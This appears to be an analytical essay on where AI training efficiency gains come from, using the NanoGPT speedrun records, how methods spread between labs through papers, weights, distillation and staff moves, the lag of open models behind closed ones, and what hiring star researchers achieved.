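In April 2026 METR classified the 77 records that 36 contributors had set since May 2024. Training time had fallen from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. An AI coding tool helped METR sort the records by where each idea came from and how deep it was. Imported ideas came straight from a paper or a software library, adapted ideas needed significant changes, and invented ideas originated in the contest. The shares in the table are rough because the individual speedups multiply to slightly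 more than 31.

| Origin of the idea | Combined speedup | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Imported | 6.7 | 55% |
| Adapted | 3.0 | 32% |
| Invented | 1.6 | 14% |

METR classified changes by depth as shallow (such as adjusting a setting or installing a newer library), moderate, deep or breakthroughs. Shallow and moderate changes produced about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup, or 89% on the logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues attributed almost exactly the same share to two large changes.

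A shallow change can still produce a large improvement. Record 12 cut training time by 30%, mostly by switching to FlexAttention, a new tool for programming attention efficiently. The tool was easy to use, but other people had done sophisticated engineering to build it. The contest credits the person who installed the tool and does not count the hours its creators spent on it.

The clearest breakthrough was an optimiser called Muon, which set the third record. An ordinary optimiser may change a layer of the network strongly in a few directions and barely at all in many others. Muon makes the changes about equally strong in every direction. If the proposed change is a matrix with the decomposition U × S × Vᵀ, where S holds the strengths, Muon replaces it with approximately U × Vᵀ. It computes this using Newton–Schulz iteration, a decades-old method that needs only matrix multiplication, which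 AI chips do very quickly.

Developers have since used Muon in much larger models, including GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. Yet all the invented ideas together, including Muon, made the speedrun only 1.6 times faster. Later entrants also improved Muon. One adopted a more accurate version of its central calculation, and another halved the work in one step by noticing that the result was symmetric. Each change saved about a second. A count of breakthroughs would include Muon but omit these two changes, even though everyone who entered afterwards benefited from them.

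The early records were much easier to set than the later ones. Entrants had cut the time to about three minutes by January 2025, mainly by applying methods already known elsewhere. By a rough calculation, the first 18 records improved speed by an average of about 16% each, and the next 64 by about 1.3% each. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, Muon, compared with a third of the later ones.

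The contest then stalled near three minutes until July 2025. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, an account by one of the contributors, lists 16 changes that ended the stall. None saved more than about four seconds. One reduced the number of a certain kind of setting in the model from 64 to 56, which made training faster for reasons the contributor didn't fully understand. The contributor came up with most of the changes while working outside AI, after studying language models in their spare time for only six months. They advised testing many plausible ideas quickly instead of trying to work out in advance which were good.

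This is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress needs rare genius, but it doesn't show that anyone could have made these improvements. The code was public throughout the stall, yet nobody found them for half a year. Persistence and an unusual way of looking at the problem may have been scarce too.

### What another 1% costs

In July 2026 METR estimated how much human work the later gains required. Two prolific contributors described six of their records, which had taken between 5 and 40 hours each. Together they took about 140 hours and improved speed by 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. METR also asked an AI model to estimate the effort behind every record from its code, then raised the estimates because they were too low for the six known cases. The result was about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, each 1% cost about $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

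By METR's estimates, the whole contest took about 1,650 hours of work up to April 2026, worth about $250,000. Most of those hours went into ideas that failed. One contributor spent three days over Christmas trying about 30 ideas, and the one that worked, a new form of attention, improved speed by 3.1%. Before the nineteenth record, a 1% gain had cost about $200, not counting the research that entrants borrowed. An imported idea took about two hours of work per 1% gain, and an invented one took about eight times as long.

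Since then, the hours of work needed for each 1% gain in training speed have stayed surprisingly level, even though training has become more than twice as fast. In the innovation economics formula given earlier, this means that β is close to zero, so past progress hasn't made the next 1% gain harder. The contributors told METR that good ideas were becoming scarcer, but that better tools and intuition had made up for it. At this rate, doubling the speed again would take about 1,100 hours, or roughly seven months of full-time work for one person. METR doubts that the hours needed per 1% would stay level over a wider range.

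The estimate probably leaves out a good deal of work. One of the two contributors spent about 500 further hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas in general. METR did not include those hours, which equal nearly a third of its total for all contributors. The data also leave out people who tried but never set a record.

By April 2026, ten of the 38 contributors had produced 90% of the total speedup. This concentration is not a clear measure of talent, because people who arrived early could make large gains by importing known methods. The two contributors whom METR interviewed had set 30% of all records but produced only 12% of the speedup. If they had joined in mid-2024 with the same skills, their share of the speedup would probably have been much larger.

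### How many people a large step needs

The contest shows that many small steps can come mainly from a few people. One large step can also draw on the work of many people. The transformer's eight designers, for example, relied on components that others had already published. Gundlach and colleagues count the whole move from LSTMs to transformers as one change, but someone who counted attention, parallel reading and the other components separately would find several smaller steps by different groups.

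The efficiency gain from the transformer kept growing after its eight inventors had finished. On Gundlach and colleagues' curves, the transformer reduced the compute needed for a given performance about 8-fold in a very small model and 77-fold at the budgets of 2017. By 2023 the reduction was 352-fold, even with badly balanced scaling. If compute had stopped growing in 2017, the gain would have stayed at 77-fold. It grew because other people built faster chips, collected more text and wrote software to spread one training run over thousands of processors. Gundlach and colleagues don't count such software as an efficiency gain, because it makes large runs feasible without reducing the number of operations.

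Balanced scaling depended even more on resources. The 2022 paper that corrected Kaplan's rule had 22 authors. Byrnes suggests that nobody had corrected it earlier because the mistake mattered little until training runs became enormous, and because finding it required many expensive runs. On his account, a company that could afford those runs would have found the error once it became important, whoever worked there.

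Still, large steps of this kind leave room for individual judgement. Suppose a new design is 10% less efficient than the current one in a small test, but its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. With a thousand times the compute, it would be about seven times as efficient as the current design. A researcher who looked only at the small test would discard it. One who could afford larger tests, or could tell from small ones which ideas would improve with scale, would keep it. A discovery like this could therefore depend on rare research taste as well as money.

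### What a small contest leaves out

The rules of the speedrun favour small improvements. Entrants can't choose better training data or a much larger model, so the contest excludes two of the main sources of progress since 2012. It also covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models like o1.

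Hans Gundlach has compared the speedrun with his own paper. He combined the speedrun with earlier progress on GPT-2 and estimated that training at this scale has become about 1.6 times more efficient each year since 2019. His paper implies almost the same rate for models trained with about 10¹⁸ operations between 2012 and 2023. He calls the match suspiciously close, but the estimates differ much more for 2019 to 2023, the years they both cover. The paper predicts a total gain of 2.85-fold for that period, while the rate derived from the speedrun implies 6.8-fold. He suspects that his paper missed some innovations and that some speedrun methods don't work in larger models.

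None of the speedrun's methods clearly became more valuable with scale, and the gains were slightly larger in the smallest model. That supports Gundlach and colleagues' account, in which most changes give a fixed and modest benefit. But a method that works best in large models would rarely win a contest run at one small size, so the speedrun couldn't have produced much evidence against their account. The contest did still produce a useful method, Muon.

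Testing an idea on the speedrun also takes unusually little time and money. A full training run takes less than two minutes, and the two contributors METR interviewed each spent only about $3,000–4,000 on computing for all their records. One said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". A persistent amateur can therefore try dozens of ideas in a few days, and AI agents can run thousands of experiments, although Prime Intellect found that the agents struggle to come up with new ideas. Research taste is probably more valuable at the frontier, where METR warns that researchers may have to spend millions of dollars on training before they know whether a change has helped.

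## How results pass from one project to another

Testing a single idea at the frontier can cost millions of dollars, so a laboratory saves a lot of money by learning what has already worked for a rival. It can learn this from papers, publicly available code and models, the answers of a rival's model, shared suppliers, and people who change employers. These channels differ in how much information they carry and how easily a company can close them.

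### Papers, code and weights

Anyone can read a paper on the day it appears, but readers still have to make the method work. Even a rough description can help them. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, outsiders knew little more than its broad design. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team still built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within about seven months. On one measure of accuracy, RoseTTAFold scored about 80%, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. DeepMind published its full method on the same day RoseTTAFold appeared, so the academics had worked out the details without it.

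An AI company may copy a result even faster. DeepSeek and Moonshot took about four months to match o1, but Anson Ho of Epoch AI had heard that Anthropic did it in about two weeks. This is hearsay, and Anthropic may already have been working on something similar. Even a company that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, gives rivals more than a paper does. They can use it the same day, study its design and train it further. But the parameters don't show how the developer produced them. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers a Mozilla report that counted 16 notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Some open models are also too big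 for most people to run. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a setup of at least 64 AI chips for it.

Companies can close this channel by publishing less. Meta published the parameters of its Llama models but has not published those of Muse Spark, which it released in April 2026. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that 51% of the 96 models RedMonk tracks are open in some form. However, the wait between announcing a model and releasing its parameters has grown, increasingly for commercial reasons.

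The leading American laboratories also disclose little about training. Epoch AI lists an estimate of training compute for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, but none for Claude Opus 4, 4.5, 4.6 or 4.7. It lists estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2 and several other Chinese open models. Without such figures, a competitor can't easily tell whether Anthropic has found a better method, which might be copied, or has just bought more chips.

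### Learning from a rival's answers

A company can also put millions of questions to a rival's model and train its own model on the answers. People usually call this distillation, although the term originally meant training on all the probabilities that a model assigns to possible outputs. Distillation transfers abilities without revealing the method behind them. It can start on the day a model goes on sale and doesn't need much text. To pass on R1's reasoning, DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%, but one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

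Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation, or training their models on Claude's answers. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. At 10,000 tokens each, that would be 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for its smaller models. Ho guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a company needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. He also expects companies that use it to need their own reinforcement learning. Distilled models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge.

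Observers disagree about how much distillation has mattered. In the newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert argues that it contributed at most a relatively small part of Kimi K3's ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why the model did much worse than its American rivals in cyberattack tests by British and American government institutes. A model trained on another model's answers would learn little about subjects on which the original refuses to help.

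The original developer can block suspicious accounts, but someone can always open new ones. Selling the model only to selected customers is more effective, although it costs the developer revenue.

### Suppliers and staff

Suppliers spread improvements to many laboratories at once. FlexAttention, the tool behind one of the largest gains in the NanoGPT speedrun, comes with PyTorch, a free programming library that much of the field uses. Nvidia sells similar chips to most of the leading companies. Improvements from shared suppliers keep competitors at a similar level even when they learn nothing from each other.

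Suppliers that write training examples for several laboratories also learn what each is trying to teach its models. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of one such supplier, Scale AI, and journalists soon reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. Laboratories can limit leaks of their plans with contracts or by writing the examples themselves.

What researchers remember is much harder to control. 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese report on the market for AI researchers, describes a training "recipe" as including the size of the model, the proportions of different kinds of data, the training route and the tricks that make it all work. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people carry with them without writing it down. The people who trained a model also remember which experiments failed and how they fixed problems.

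One full-scale experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan, or even more than 100 million. A new employee who remembers that an idea failed can therefore save an employer more than several years' salary. Some people reveal such knowledge before they change jobs, in job interviews, which are the most frequent source of technical leaks according to 华尔街见闻. ByteDance's AI division, which lost nearly 70 key technical staff in one year, keeps two similarly able teams in its most important research areas so that one can take over if a rival hires the other away.

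One recruiter said that only about 200 people in China could lead the large-scale training of a new model. Recruiters benefit when researchers seem scarce, so the figure may be too low. The know-how a new employee brings goes out of date, because it covers only what their previous employer had learned by the time they left.

An experiment with AI agents gives some further evidence that a written description can be insufficient for reproducing a result. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code behind one NanoGPT record and asked them to reproduce the improvement that set the next record. The agents struggled even with detailed hints, which ranged from an outline of the code to a description like one in a research paper. But an experienced human might have managed with the same hints, and AI agents have become much more capable since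 2025.

### How far apart projects are

The best-known measure of the gap between projects is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI had estimated the lag at three months in October 2025.

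The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, giving models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months before. AISI also tested GLM-5.2 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The open models that AISI tested from January to September 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

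The table adds newer estimates. Two come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and one of these is based on questions about photographs of partly built IKEA furniture. Mozilla, which advocates open models, estimated the lag in the length of tasks models can complete. The latest figure comes from the engineer Sebastian Raschka. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* describes his comparison.

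| What the test measures | Source and date | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | Epoch AI, October 2025 | 3 months |
| General ability | Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking | AISI, mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Length of task | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Furniture assembly | Epoch AI, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Hacking | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
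| General ability | Raschka, in HeadTopics, December 2026 | Mostly 2–6 months |

These estimates measure how much earlier a closed model reached the open model's level, not how long open models will take to reach the level of today's best closed model. Edwards and Emberson's average gap was 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, open models would need about seven months to gain 8 points.

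In July 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gave Kimi K3 a preliminary score of about 155.5, roughly five months behind American models. The lag behind Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had an estimated score of 161, may be longer. If the trend for Chinese models continues, one would reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's launch.

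Public tests may also make the gap look too small, since developers can train their models to do well on them. *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Private tests can make the gap look too large if the tester runs an open model through an outside company that serves it badly. Similar test scores are also weak evidence that models are similarly useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, although it had come close to o1 on several tests.

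The closed models are closer to one another. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on Epoch's index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for about a year before that. But a rival company took the lead fewer than 17 times, because the count includes models that overtook others from the same company, as when OpenAI's o1 replaced o1-mini and o3-pro replaced o3.

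### Whether small gaps prove that results spread

If Hanson's argument for sharing is right, the gaps between projects should be small. But the gaps could also stay small because projects have similar amounts of hardware or make the same discoveries independently.

Hardware is the easier explanation to check. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150 on Epoch AI's index, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about 11 times less compute to train, though it calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative. If better methods halve the compute needed every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the time between the releases explains a factor of only about 1.6. The remaining factor of about seven would reflect some mix of Moonshot's own ideas, copying and measurement error.

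Similar hardware budgets could still explain why the richest companies stay close to one another, but they don't guarantee it. xAI released Grok 4 a month before GPT-5 and used an estimated eight times as much compute as GPT-5 did, yet Grok 4 scored only 147. If these estimates are roughly right, xAI did not yet have whatever made GPT-5 so efficient. This is evidence against the idea that important methods quickly spread to everyone.

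The compute budgets of smaller companies also suggest that copying is incomplete. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could get complete training recipes from rivals. Ho also points out that results spread in both directions. If a company with ten times as much compute learns as much from its smaller competitors as they learn from it, its advantage stays the same. Copying narrows the gap only when the follower gains more, as it usually does from distillation.

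Independent discovery can be hard to rule out, because two teams that read the same papers and use the same chips may make similar improvements without any contact. But a team working independently shouldn't slow down when its rivals become more secretive. One test is whether followers fall further behind after a leading company closes a channel through which its results had spread.

Anthropic came close to running this test in April 2026, when it released Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so most competitors couldn't train on its answers. In Raschka's comparison, an open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in early November. According to scaling01, the earlier Fable 5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview. If so, an open model took about seven months to catch up with it rather than 11, which suggests that restricting access slowed followers only a little.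 But Raschka used a different index, and Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, so others could train on its answers from then on.

Copied material may also leave traces, as copied citations do when they repeat a misprint. Analysts have compared the words and phrases that different models overuse and used them to draw family trees of the models. One tree suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's answers to training on Google's. Independent discovery wouldn't normally lead two models to overuse the same phrases, but training on the same web pages might, especially now that so many pages contain AI-written text. Ho isn't sure how much weight to give this evidence.

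### Models that outsiders can't test

A company may be further ahead than its public models suggest. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch and 15 weeks before the public could use Fable 5. If a competitor matched Fable 5 four months after its release, it would be about seven and a half months behind what Anthropic's staff had been using, assuming the February version was already as good as the final one.

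The competitor would have unreleased models too, so the true gap depends on which company holds its models back longer. scaling01 thinks American laboratories spend more time on safety testing, which could add about a month to their lead. But Raschka dates an open model from the day its parameters become available, so a developer that delays that release for commercial reasons looks further behind than it is.

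If a developer doesn't release a model, competitors can't train on its answers, and they may not know that it exists or that its method works. The developer can still use it to speed up research. Ho expects this to matter more within a few years, and it could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in compute stays the same. Outsiders could check whether the gap in ability is widening if several laboratories published dated test scores for their internal models, including those they never release.

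## What hiring star researchers has achieved

A laboratory that falls behind can also try to hire the people who put its rivals ahead. In 2025 and 2026 the largest AI companies offered some researchers more money than most start-ups ever raise. If a few exceptional people drive progress, a laboratory's models should improve after such people arrive and worsen after they leave. This test is imperfect because many researchers choose companies that already have plenty of money and chips.

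### How Meta bought a team

Meta had a bad start to 2025, reportedly abandoning Llama Behemoth, the largest model in its Llama 4 series, after disappointing early tests, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's AI brain drain raises retention concerns*. In June it paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in the data supplier Scale AI, whose co-founder, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's chief AI officer. eWeek's *Meta's New Superintelligence Division* describes a memo in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, put Wang and the former GitHub head Nat Friedman in charge of a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and listed 11 other recruits. Wang was known for building a company rather than for research, so the most expensive part of Meta's plan tested the value of a manager and a supplier more than that of a star researcher.

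That June, OpenAI's Sam Altman said Meta had offered many of his staff $100 million signing bonuses and that "none of our best people" had accepted so far, as quoted in Windows Central's *Mark Zuckerberg’s strategy*. According to 宁明亮Seerning's Chinese essay on AI salaries, *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (2026), Meta's spokesman Andy Stone denied that anyone had received such a bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* repeats an unattributed report in *Wired* that $100 million was the total for the first year of a larger deal. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* puts the largest packages at $300 million over four years. Meta may well have offered $100 million for a first year without offering it as a signing bonus. Both companies also had reasons to word their statements carefully, since Altman wanted his remaining staff to look loyal and Meta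 didn't want every future recruit to expect the same pay.

Meta soon hired at least 16 scientists and engineers from other companies, ten of them from OpenAI. One was Shengjia Zhao, a key researcher on o1, whom Zuckerberg named chief scientist of the new group in July, Fortune (2025) reported. A leaked list of the group's 44 members, described by Sohail in *Meta’s Superintelligence Team Currently Comprises Of 44 Employees*, suggests that 40% had worked at OpenAI.

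Meanwhile, in late 2025, Meta cut jobs across its AI unit, including in the research laboratory that Yann LeCun had founded in 2013. According to R&D World, people familiar with the unit considered it bloated, with research and product teams competing for computing resources. LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, then left to found a start-up. Wilkins, in *Your Jaw Will Hit the Floor When You Find Out How Much*, mentions tension between LeCun and Wang. LeCun's departure is a poor test of whether Meta needed him for its language models, because he doubts that such models can lead to human-level intelligence and wanted to pursue other methods.

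Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, about nine months after Zuckerberg's memo, and added Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model, in August. A month later, Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch had put off leaving until Meta had successfully launched its Muse models and assistant. Tulloch had turned Meta down in the summer of 2025 before joining that October, and he stayed less than a year.

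### Whether the hiring worked

With Muse Spark, Meta showed that it could produce a new line of models quickly. To catch up with its rivals, it would also have had to improve faster than they did. Llama 4 came out in April 2025, a year before Muse Spark, and the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was rising by about 14 points a year. A Meta model that scored 14 points higher than its predecessor would therefore have been no closer to the leaders. Both scores would also have to come from the same version of the index, because replacing easy tests with hard ones can lower a model's score even if the model hasn't changed.

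Even a large improvement in Meta's models would have several possible causes. *Google abandons $200M Scale AI partnership after Meta's $14.3B stake* (Buntz, 2025) reports that Meta planned to spend about $65 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025. *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company was carrying out a three-year plan to spend more than $600 billion in the United States on developing superintelligence. That averages more than $200 billion a year, roughly three times the 2025 figure, though the plan may cover more than buildings and equipment. With so much more hardware, a team of ordinary ability would probably also have built better models.

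Meta was already one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips when its Behemoth model disappointed its developers. Chips alone had not been enough, which is some evidence that the researchers it then hired mattered. But Meta changed its managers, its organisation and its relationship with a major data supplier at the same time, so not all the credit belongs to the people it hired for their research skill.

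The recruits also brought know-how from their previous employers, such as experience of building o1. For forecasting AGI, transferring know-how is very different from making a discovery. Suppose Meta was twelve months behind the leader and its new staff halved the gap. The world's most capable model would be no better, and the laboratory that lost those staff might have slowed down. The field would benefit later if Meta found something that its rivals would have missed.

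### How many people stayed

Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to a widely repeated count published in August 2026. 宁明亮Seerning attributes the count to People in AI, a firm that analyses LinkedIn data, and advises using it only for rough comparisons between companies. The count relies on keyword searches and on what people write in their own profiles. The net loss of seven is too small to trust, because an error in classifying just 1% of these 1,563 moves would affect about 16 people.

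The count also covers far more people than the star recruits. *People in AI* put Meta's annual loss rate at about 19%, which implies a pool of roughly 4,100 research scientists, while Meta's whole superintelligence group had just under 3,000 employees after the cuts of late 2025. The 44 people on the leaked list would make up less than 6% of the 778 arrivals, so whether they all stayed or all left would not change the total much.

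*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports a count more favorable to Meta. The British firm Zeki Data found three arrivals at Meta for every departure in 2025, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. Zeki's count includes engineers as well as scientists and covers an earlier period, so the two counts could both be accurate.

Many of the people who left Meta weren't rejecting its stars or strategy, and Meta had dismissed some of them. Gergely writes in *Meta’s self-inflicted resignation-wave* that the company also laid off 10% of its staff while profits were at a record, and moved 20–30% of its software engineers to labelling data with almost no notice. Meta already had a retention problem before the hiring spree. It had kept 64% of the employees it had hired over the previous two years, compared with 80% at Anthropic, according to figures from the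 venture capital firm SignalFire that Fortune (2025) reported.

### Google and Noam Shazeer

Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's eight inventors, left Google in 2021 to co-found the chatbot company Character.AI. Google brought him back in 2024 through a $2.7 billion deal. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint* says that Google particularly wanted him to improve its reasoning models, which still hadn't caught up with OpenAI's and Anthropic's when he left for OpenAI in June 2026.

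Google's $2.7 billion paid for a licence to Character.AI's technology as well as the return of Shazeer, his co-founder Daniel De Freitas and part of the research team. What remained of the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and 宁明亮Seerning reports that Disney made an opening bid of $20 million for some of its remaining technology licences, less than 1% of what Google had paid two years earlier. The low bid may mean that the people were worth most of the money, but AI technology also loses value quickly, and a start-up can fail for many other reasons.

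Google's results under Shazeer can't easily be credited to him either, since he led its Gemini models together with Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, and Google had an enormous supply of chips. His departure may provide a better test. Dean and Vinyals left in August 2026 to start a company, Discovery Loop, so Google lost all three leaders within about two months. If Gemini keeps pace with competing models through 2027, it will be hard to argue that any of the three was irreplaceable at Google. Models released in late 2026 would be weaker evidence, because the three had presumably helped to prepare them.

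Zeki's data suggest that Google has more replacements than the headlines imply. About two people were joining DeepMind for each one who left. At that ratio, 100 departures would include about 19 specialists in language models and related systems, while the 200 arrivals would include about 31, a gain of 12. The firm nevertheless describes DeepMind as having a net loss in language models, because these specialists made up 19.2% of the people who left over twelve months but only 15.6% of those who joined. The estimated gain is a simple count that treats a new graduate and Shazeer as equal.

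Secrecy may also have contributed to the departures. DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers, and Zeki's researchers think its stricter rules made it less attractive to people who want to publish. If so, keeping papers from competitors may lead some of the researchers who wrote them to join those competitors. Of the people who left DeepMind in the twelve months to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

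### Two companies founded by stars

Prominent researchers have also started companies, where their contribution should be easier to see than it is inside Google or Meta. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Investors valued it at $5 billion within a year and at $32 billion by April 2025. According to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?*, it still had no product in January 2026. Sutskever set out to build superintelligence before selling anything, so the lack of a product doesn't prove that the company has failed, but it means outsiders can measure only investors' expectations. Meta tried to buy the company and, when that failed, hired its chief executive, Gross.

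Thinking Machines Lab has released a product, but a modest one compared with its reputation. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded it in February 2025, and about 20 former OpenAI employees joined her. She raised $2 billion before the company had a product. Its first product, Tinker, came out that October and helps customers adapt existing language models.

Then the founders began to leave. Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025, and Luke Metz and Barret Zoph returned to OpenAI in January 2026. By April, Meta had reportedly hired five members of the founding team, according to NDTV Profit's *Joshua Gross Rejoins Meta From Thinking Machines Lab*. In July, Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). She was reportedly also joining OpenAI, to work on using AI to improve AI. The company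 was still growing, and had about 130 employees in April. Its recruits included Soumith Chintala, the creator of PyTorch.

It would be premature for a believer in accumulation to conclude that these companies' famous researchers achieved little. Murati's $2 billion was about 3% of what Meta planned to spend on buildings and equipment in 2025 alone, and neither company was two years old when these accounts described its products. The two companies do show how hard it is to keep a group of stars together without a large company's resources. One former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2026) that money was the main reason people left Thinking Machines. Shares in an established laboratory also looked safer than shares in a new one.

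Top researchers also say they care about access to computing power and freedom to pursue their own approach. The best-equipped laboratories therefore end up with the most sought-after people, which makes the effects of talent and hardware harder to separate. Frequent moves also make it harder to trace what one researcher contributed. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reports that Metz joined Meta in August 2026, so he had worked at three laboratories in eight months. Nobody outside those laboratories could tell which later models he had contributed to.

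### DeepSeek's less famous researchers

DeepSeek produced R1, one of the most admired models of 2025, without recruiting famous researchers from American laboratories. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. R1's success therefore counts against the idea that a company needs the small group of researchers whom OpenAI, Google and Meta hire from one another.

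DeepSeek's case is weaker evidence against the importance of talent. A researcher can be exceptionally able before anyone abroad has heard of them, and DeepSeek may have been good at finding such people. Its researchers also had help beyond their own skill. They had o1's example to follow, and DeepSeek's parent, a hedge fund, had already bought thousands of Nvidia chips. DeepSeek didn't keep a clear lead over its Chinese rivals. By mid-2026 analysts were comparing the best American models with Moonshot's Kimi K3, which suggests that other teams could do similar work.

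### What a salary measures

Researchers' pay can't replace the difficult comparisons, because a company pays for what a researcher is worth to it, which can be very different from how much sooner that researcher helps the field make a discovery. Pay is still some evidence of talent, since companies know far more than outsiders about who solved which problem and presumably wouldn't offer $300 million to someone they considered ordinary.

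The earlier race between a star and twenty ordinary researchers, each a tenth as productive as the star, shows why. Suppose two companies each employ ten of the ordinary researchers, and being first is worth $3 billion. The table shows what happens when each company tries to hire the star.

| Where the star works | Company A's chance of being first | Expected wait for the discovery |
|---|---|---|
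| Company A | 2 in 3 | 8 months |
| Company B | 1 in 3 | 8 months |
| Neither | 1 in 2 | 12 months |

Hiring the star instead of letting B do so raises A's chance of winning by a third, so A should be willing to pay up to $1 billion. Half of that is the value of improving A's chances compared with a race in which neither company hires the star. The other half is the value of keeping the star away from B. Yet the discovery arrives after 8 months on average whichever company hires the star.

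Suppose that better tools make everyone ten times as fast. The star's absence would then delay the discovery by only about 12 days instead of 4 months, but each company's chance of winning would stay the same, and so would the $1 billion. Pay can therefore be enormous even when someone else would have made the discovery almost as soon.

宁明亮Seerning makes a similar argument without the model, saying that companies bid according to what they would lose if a rival hired the person, and pay a premium for whichever job is currently the bottleneck. If the bottleneck moves, someone with the same skills becomes less valuable. Chinese recruiters also justify high salaries by the cost of computing. A researcher who makes training 10% cheaper saves $10 million on a $100 million run and $100 million on a $1 billion run, and the difference comes entirely from the employer buying more chips.

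Companies may also pay star researchers partly to help recruit and keep others. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) notes that one or two important hires can attract more, while a prominent departure can lead others to leave. When Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed.

Other pay has little to do with anyone's individual record. OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 people, many of whom presumably did no research. Laboratories also watch one another's salaries closely, and Erik Meijer, a former engineering director at Meta, told Fortune (2025) that their pay ends up very similar on average. Some researchers want to earn as much as possible now because they expect AI to take over more of their work, which would weaken their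 bargaining position.

Anthropic shows that the highest bidder doesn't always get the best people. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that it won't raise salaries to stop rivals from hiring its staff, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). Yet in 2025 it gained far more people for each one it lost than Meta did. Money still mattered, since employees could expect their shares to rise before a stock market listing, and Amodei has reportedly worried that newcomers are joining for that reason. Stars also weren't necessarily responsible for Anthropic's success, because its research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022, and many of the people it added aren't famous.

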